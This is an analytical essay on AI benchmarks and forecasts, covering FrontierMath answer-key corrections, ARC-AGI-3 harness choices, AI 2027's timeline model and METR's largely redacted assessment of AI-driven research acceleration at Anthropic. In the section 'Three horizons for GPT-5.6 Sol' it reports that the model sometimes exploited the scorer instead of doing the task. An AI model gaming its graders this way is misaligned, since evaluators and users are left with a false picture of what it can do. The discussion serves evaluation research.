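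Epoch AI notes that this difference is not statistically significant, but 53 problems are too few for a sensitive test. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from a score 5 points higher on the withheld problems to one 25 points higher on those OpenAI could access, so a considerable advantage from access remains possible. On Tier 4, the hardest problems, GPT-5.4 Pro did much better on those OpenAI had not seen (55% against 25%), although there were only 48 problems. The two comparisons show no consistent sign that OpenAI's access raised the score.

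### The effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and win, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another, and both scores are correct.

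ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier moves are not lost. When ARC Prize varied how much reasoning Astra did, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness.

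OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) recommends testing models with the settings that OpenAI uses in its products. ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action, and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's staff changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

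ARC Prize wants to compare all models under the same conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win with a minimal interface. Both positions are reasonable. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter score is better for finding out what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score, but the first comparison made its performance look nearly perfect.

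TNW also reports that the magazine *Fortune* found OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. OpenAI first listed a FrontierMath score of 87.8% for a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then changed it to 78% and later to 83%. Some of the changes favoured competitors. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. That may be true, but readers can't judge such a change without knowing which settings produced each figure.

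Research organisations make choices of this kind too. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on each FrontierMath problem, because newer models kept reaching the old limit. It reran only some of the recent, stronger models, so comparisons with older models on that version of the benchmark may mix scores obtained under different limits. Epoch AI records the change in a public log, so a careful reader can allow for it.

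### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a harder choice about how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's results, because the model sometimes cheated by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating.

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's success rate considerably. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, passing 10 honestly, cheating on 6 and failing 4. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Such differences on the longest tasks can greatly change the time horizon METR calculates from its curve.

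Each rule has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model gets no credit for tasks that it could have done honestly. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated treats the model as if it would have done about as well on them as on the others, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If cheating counts as success, the horizon partly measures skill at fooling a scorer. Counting cheating as failure seems best for someone who wants to know how much work the model actually completed, but it is less informative about what the model could do if it stopped cheating.

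The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The two higher figures are also far beyond METR's 16-hour limit, so they would be doubtful even if everyone agreed on the rule.

### Whether the rankings changed

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. This is to be expected, because errors in an answer key lower every model's score. If 40% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 54%, and one that can solve 60% scores 36%. Correcting the key keeps them in the same order but widens the gap from 18 points to 30.

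It is harder to say how much the corrections raised the scores. In *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise on Tier 4, from about 35% to 72.5%, to the corrected problems. GPT-5.5 went from about 17 correct answers to 29 or 30, but Epoch AI had corrected only 12 problems in the tier. The corrections could explain the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 solved practically all 12 corrected problems. The two scores come from different sources, so different settings or ordinary variation between runs probably contributed.

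Memorised solutions are more likely than a faulty answer key to change a ranking, because some models have been trained on more of a benchmark than others. The choice of harness can also change a ranking. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, about twice the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia. Comparing that result with Astra's Standard score would put Claude Opus 5 first.

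METR's rule on cheating similarly changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly behind if its score is 11.3 hours, as it is under one treatment of cheating, and far ahead if its score is 71 hours, as it is under another.

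## Forecasts and how they have turned out

Nobody can replicate a forecast, because the period it covers happens only once. Outsiders can check its inputs and model immediately, but they have to wait to check its accuracy. The first deadlines in some of the best-known AI forecasts have now passed, so there is a short record of their accuracy.

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a number. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score, which Nguyen and Fithian used to compare curves, is a proper rule in which lower scores are better. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with one writer's verdicts, includes a 60% chance from Aidan McLau that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (an unsolved mathematics problem with a $1 million reward) in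 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36. If a model had succeeded, he would have scored 0.4², or 0.16. Assuming he really believed 60%, his expected score was 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Claiming 50% would have given him a worse expected score of 0.25, and claiming certainty would have raised it to 0.40.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, the events they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and so on. Measuring this takes dozens of forecasts, so one miss at 60% doesn't show that someone is a bad forecaster. Many prominent AI forecasts are single dates or stories without probabilities, so nobody can score them this way.

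### How AI 2027 arrived at its date

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is partly a story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it, his median had moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and readers could treat the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that alone won't show that the authors were badly calibrated.

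They supported the story with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of its two methods starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which the authors put at 15 minutes. Each forecaster then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks, and a colleague chose a month and a half. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which every later doubling also takes 4.5 months, and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, n doublings take

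4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

which is always less than 45 months, however large n is. After 45 months the horizon is infinite.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time at a constant 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

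The two forecasters disagreed by a factor of 80 about how capable the AI would have to be. That difference shifts the date by 28 months on the first curve but by less than eight on the second. The model then shortens all these times to allow for AI speeding up its own development, and adds a few months for the superhuman coder to become cheap.

The infinite horizon is one of the main complaints in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). titotal, a computational physicist who also found the error in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, went through the model's code. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date in the simulations was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. A model meant to extend METR's measurements should be more sensitive to them. It was very sensitive to the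 10% reduction, for which the model included no uncertainty.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI assistance had made progress in 2025 about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3% to 30% from AI tools. With the AI speed-up included, the median superexponential curve did not match METR's past data either. And another curve with three adjustable numbers fitted that data just as well as the superexponential one without the speed-up, but gave a horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one. Jonas Moss later had the same difficulty with METR's larger dataset.

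The forecasters preferred their second method, which begins by predicting when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench. They fitted a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it. The simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, and one of them had put most of his probability on dates earlier than the curve suggested.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demands too close a match to past data in several places. That seems fair where a forecast includes something new, such as AI doing its own research, because there is little past data on it. The argument is a weaker answer to titotal's criticism of the backwards run, because in that run the model conflicted with a forecaster's own estimate.

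### What the authors changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and conceded several points. They agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast, which did not come from the model, did not represent the model's typical results. They also dropped an argument for superexponential growth based on companies releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, shorter delays would make progress look faster than it was.

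They did not accept the main conclusion. They argued that this kind of forecast has to include factors that lack good data, and that forecasters should adjust fitted curves when they have reason to. They called their model the "least bad" available. One reader replied that well-informed people finding a date plausible is a different kind of evidence from a trend leading to that date. That distinction is a good guide to using the forecast, which deserves the weight of informed judgement but gains little from the simulations.

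The forecasts then changed a lot. Lifland's next version of the model, in mid-2025, had medians of 2029 and 2030, though it still gave superhuman coders a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new model released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding is fully automated. By April 2026 the dates were getting earlier again.

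### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gave each quantitative prediction a pace. For example, something that took 18 months instead of the predicted 12 has a pace of about 67%. Overall, it found that progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

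The overall figure depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging over categories of prediction gives the 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction is 84%. The authors preferred the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative about AI progress. Their choice made the scenario look worse, so it doesn't seem self-serving.

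The grade for METR's 80% horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but only 66% as fast as on the graph the authors had shared, which contained an error. Most readers had seen the graph, while the model's runs were in the code.

The scenario also predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. Its authors counted the best actual score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, about a fifth of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside writer, reports 80% for the same model, about three fifths of the rise, and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month after the deadline. Different test settings probably explain the two scores for Opus 4.1. The 85% target may also have been impossible to reach honestly, because the benchmark contained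 faulty problems that OpenAI later found.

The financial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research got the lowest grade, 17%. One of the authors explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Revising the starting point can lead to a bad grade even if the speed-up has grown as fast as predicted.

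In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from removing the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but the misses should stay on the record for judging the forecasters. The AI Futures Project did report new misses in the same update. The scenario has China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the forecasters saw no sign that this had happened.

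Forecasters who grade their own predictions decide which ones count, how to weight them and what happened inside AI companies, where outsiders can't see. They also have to interpret vague predictions, such as that agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. These forecasters published their grades in a spreadsheet, so others can dispute each one.

Outside graders disagree about how accurate AI 2027 has been. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) found that progress was already behind the scenario after three and a half months, while *Checking in on AI-2027* called its mid-2025 predictions remarkably close. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the scenario overstates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can do. However, the scenario's task lengths refer to tasks like METR's, and Naam acknowledges that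 its authors expected a gap between those and real work. None of these graders set out rules before the results were known, which would have been the best protection against choosing a convenient test.

### Forecasts that were too low

The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Participants in a separate survey of forecasts for 2025 overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of the benchmark overestimate. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher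 benchmark scores, so the results are more relevant to some forecasters than to others.

The largest recent surprise was METR's estimate, in November 2026, that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI itself is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If the inference is right, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. But METR would not be surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the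 outcome is too uncertain to score the forecast reliably.

Cotra's older forecast of when AI would become transformative shows how a single input can cause a large error. She based it on trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress (the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a result). A retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, finds that she got spending and prices roughly right but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, relying mainly on one paper about an easy task, when it was actually about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a gain of less than fourfold, and 200% a year to 243-fold.

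Forecasts of when general AI will arrive still differ widely. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By late July, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the eighth survey of the institute's LEAP panel. The median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record), assuming that such AI arrives before 2100.

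Much of this gap may come from different definitions. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Changes to a forecast date also don't show how accurate it is, although repeated moves in one direction are a warning sign. If forecasters can predict that their date will be earlier next year, they should move it now.

### From task times to a published date

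Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast uses METR's measurements to estimate a date for full coding automation. METR calculates its time horizons from how long tasks take humans. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's January suite and added three new models. Kokotajlo then cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thinks full coding automation requires, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

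A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose that the 80% horizon is one hour and doubles at a constant rate. Reaching three working years takes 69 months with a doubling time of 5.5 months, and 50 months with a doubling time of 4. Also lowering the requirement to one working year reduces the total to 44 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 19 of the 25 months saved. If METR's times exaggerate the longest tasks, so that the true doubling time is 5.3 months instead of 4, the total rises to about 58 months. Someone who reads "mid-2028" in a newspaper cannot tell that it depends on how long METR's staff and contractors think a few dozen tasks take.

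By August the AI Futures Project had tried to reduce this dependence. It said that using time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, and added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the project prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, assuming that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the required speed-up at 20. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

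All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. They do use different data. But they feed into the same larger model, and the same people chose the inputs. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. The speed-up figures also come partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may misjudge it as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. If the speed-up in August was really 1.2, the top of the range in METR's later developer study, the date moves to about May 2029. (METR thinks that range is too low.)

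Organisations that look separate also share evidence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's data and the AI Futures Project's forecasts among its sources. The AI Futures forecasts already use METR's horizons, so treating all three sources as independent counts some of METR's data twice. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a joint pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The institute also asks its panel to forecast METR's horizon, and those forecasts are graded against METR's own measurements. If METR's task times are wrong, the error can affect both a forecast and the result used to grade it.

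In November, METR's Anthropic report led several forecasters to revise their predictions. Lifland and colleagues called it the biggest reason for their new forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes similar alarm from Cotra and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, and notes that the community is small and that the two are married. Agreement among forecasters who changed their minds after reading the same report is much weaker evidence than agreement reached from different data.

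Not everyone changed their views as much. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable doing so. He argues that evidence of faster AI research doesn't show that the resulting AI will soon surpass experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. People who expect slow progress usually dispute that inference, so METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds about it.

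### What one year can show

Kokotajlo has a good reputation partly because of a 2021 blog post in which he described the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judges that he got nearly everything right, apart from some dates and a predicted rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. That is a reason to take Kokotajlo's views seriously, although Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will take over research, because nothing like that happened in the years he got right.

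The two curves from the *AI 2027* model show why a forecast's accuracy in its first year is weak evidence of its accuracy in later years. Both curves start at 15 minutes and first double in 4.5 months, before any speed-up from AI research.

| Time since the start | Horizon at a constant doubling time | Horizon if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 hour 35 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes |
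| 24 months | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 months | 64 hours | about 5 working years |

After a year, METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish the curves, so forecasts based on either one would score about the same. After three years, the curves differ by a factor of about 150. A poor match in the first year is more informative than a good one, because it can rule out both curves.

Questions that resolve within a year are still the most useful check on forecasters. People can still act on the results, and a forecaster can answer enough questions to measure calibration. The annual State of AI Report (2026) writes its predictions to be checkable within about a year and never edits the wording afterwards. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it graded two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. Its success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how one counts the partial hits,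 and its own staff decided which were partial. Clearer wording and an outside judge would narrow that range.

Even careful forecasters can misjudge whether a question will have a clear answer. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster later went back to declare the prediction wrong, but found the outcome more ambiguous than expected. By contrast, the forecaster's prediction for METR's 50% horizon already looked clearly too low by early March.

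Horizon forecasts are also becoming harder to check. In a typical run of the original *AI 2027* model, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. That is well beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's earlier suite, in a range where METR relies partly on estimated task times. Outsiders can check some of the scenario's other predictions for 2026 without METR, including $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI company and a valuation of $2.5 trillion.

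## Assessments based on confidential company data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led several forecasters to bring their dates forward in November 2026, but it relies mostly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. It opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't retrace most of the reasoning behind them.

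### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might slow it down.

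Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and answers. It also shared the results of internal surveys and figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR held about 15 interviews as well. According to METR's list of the data, which thezvi quotes, the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

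This is far more than outsiders normally see, but METR inspected existing records rather than taking new measurements. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up collected data for METR and did some of the analysis. METR could notice when two sets of figures conflicted or when Anthropic drew too strong a conclusion from them, but it was less likely to notice faulty benchmark questions like those Epoch AI long overlooked in FrontierMath.

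METR then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to state whether its findings depended on the removed material.

### Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

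Because this is a ratio, it depends on the earlier growth rate as much as on the recent one. Suppose that scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after. If the earlier rate was really 13.5 points, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4, even though the recent rate is the same. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. METR also thinks the earlier progress may really have been unusually slow, in which case the ratio is correct but part of the acceleration is a return to a normal pace.

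Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates also varied with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A ratio of growth rates is also open to Lewis's objection that a one-point increase on such an index may not represent the same gain at every level.

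Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration in Anthropic's progress comes from unreleased models. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. Without such models, thezvi writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace.

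The difference matters for forecasts. If the old pace is 10 points a year, a single jump of 9 points and a lasting acceleration to 19 points a year would both give a rise of 19 points in the first year. In the second year, scores would rise by 10 points after a single jump and by 19 after a lasting acceleration. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the single jump. They are the right kind of evidence, but they cover only a few months.

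METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is a broader judgement than the 1.9 figure. It describes the pace in October 2026, not the average over the preceding year, and it also draws on the interviews and the redacted evidence. It applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, so the estimate of about two is the view most of the team came to hold.

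The numbers give little support to thezvi's reading that METR is implying it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. METR had seen the confidential evidence and still named a range slightly wider than the interval from the benchmark scores alone, though the two ranges aren't strictly comparable because METR attached no probability to its own. The confidential evidence could be more informative than the benchmark scores without pointing to a faster acceleration.

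### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI, to 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2), which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues inferred.

That figure varies a lot across METR's own range. If the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, AI speeds up progress by only about 13%. If the pace has tripled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI more than doubles the speed of progress.

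METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which would have been the most obvious alternative explanation. But AI may not account for all of the remaining acceleration, because a company can also speed up its research by hiring more people or having better ideas. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement about how to divide an uncertain acceleration among its causes.

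Anthropic's staff gave much more dramatic figures. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the maximum instead of the average.)

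METR considers the poll answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast but doesn't help with the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish. Her work as a whole then takes 54% as long, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. If she thought only of the tasks AI speeds up, she could greatly overestimate its effect on her work as a whole.

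There are other reasons to discount the polls. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR's *Featured Research* describes a later survey in which 349 technical workers gave median estimates that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubted that the real gain was even that large. Anthropic's staff have better models than most of those workers, which could explain part of the difference between the survey and the polls, but hardly all of it. METR also describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but this adds little, because reports of a twelvefold gain that nobody takes literally would be consistent with many other figures too.

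The interviews are more useful on how AI helps. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but they described early signs that it might do so soon.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it is not confident in this conclusion. Its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and might have changed again with a few more weeks of access.

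### The redactions and Anthropic's defence of them

METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

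METR acknowledges that the report therefore does not achieve transparency about its evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Both statements come from the report's opening, which *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* on uncutnews.ch reprints in German.

METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because an outside statistician might reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same numbers. METR's summary would be a good substitute for the evidence if the evidence clearly supported one conclusion.

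Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules for matching safeguards to capabilities), defended the redactions on the day METR published the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepts that Anthropic redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR is worried about. He adds that METR reached its conclusions completely independently and that he shares many of them.

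His argument is stronger for some of the evidence than for the rest. A description of a new training technique would directly help a competitor, but an estimate of how much Anthropic's algorithms improve each year would reveal much less because it doesn't explain how to achieve the improvement. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material is of each kind. They also can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for commercial or safety reasons, since both could justify the same redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest stock-market debut ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

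Even if McCandlish is right, his reasons apply to publishing the evidence, not to showing it to a second reviewer who agrees to keep it confidential. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of access. He wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena Anthropic.

Redactions on this scale are unusual for METR. Earlier in 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states in its equivalent notice that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The differences between the notices give readers a rough idea of how much each report depends on hidden evidence.

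### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can test some of METR's conclusions now and others later, but a few only METR and Anthropic can assess.

| Conclusion | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores are growing 1.9 times as fast | Scores of released models on public benchmarks | Scores of unreleased models and results on private benchmarks |
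| Training compute did not cause the acceleration | Rough outside estimates of the computing power behind released models | How much Anthropic actually used |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Very little | Nearly all the evidence |
| No major bottleneck in the next 12 months | Progress up to late 2027 | METR's reading of the evidence now |
| Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration | The wording of the public report | The private version, apart from what METR quotes |

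Public data do not yet confirm or rule out the most important conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, which shows no sign of a doubling. But that trend follows the best released model from any company, so Anthropic could have sped up considerably without changing it much.

A better test will come when Anthropic releases the models that METR saw, or their successors, and others can test them. A score well above the trend of Anthropic's models before October 2025 would support METR's conclusion, although the released version of a model may differ from the one METR assessed. A lower score would be harder to interpret because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most questions and have little room to improve.

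Outsiders have also tried to infer the effect of AI from figures Anthropic has published. The company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Anyone can dispute his assumptions, which is an advantage over the redacted evidence. Still, the eightfold figure comes from Anthropic, and a gain for individual researchers is not the same as faster progress for the company.

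### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published lower figures than METR's in the months before the report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Anthropic then gave further estimates in system cards, which it publishes with new models to describe their tests and risks. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi.

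The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 differ because METR added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae reports. The September figure of "at least 1.5" is consistent with both.

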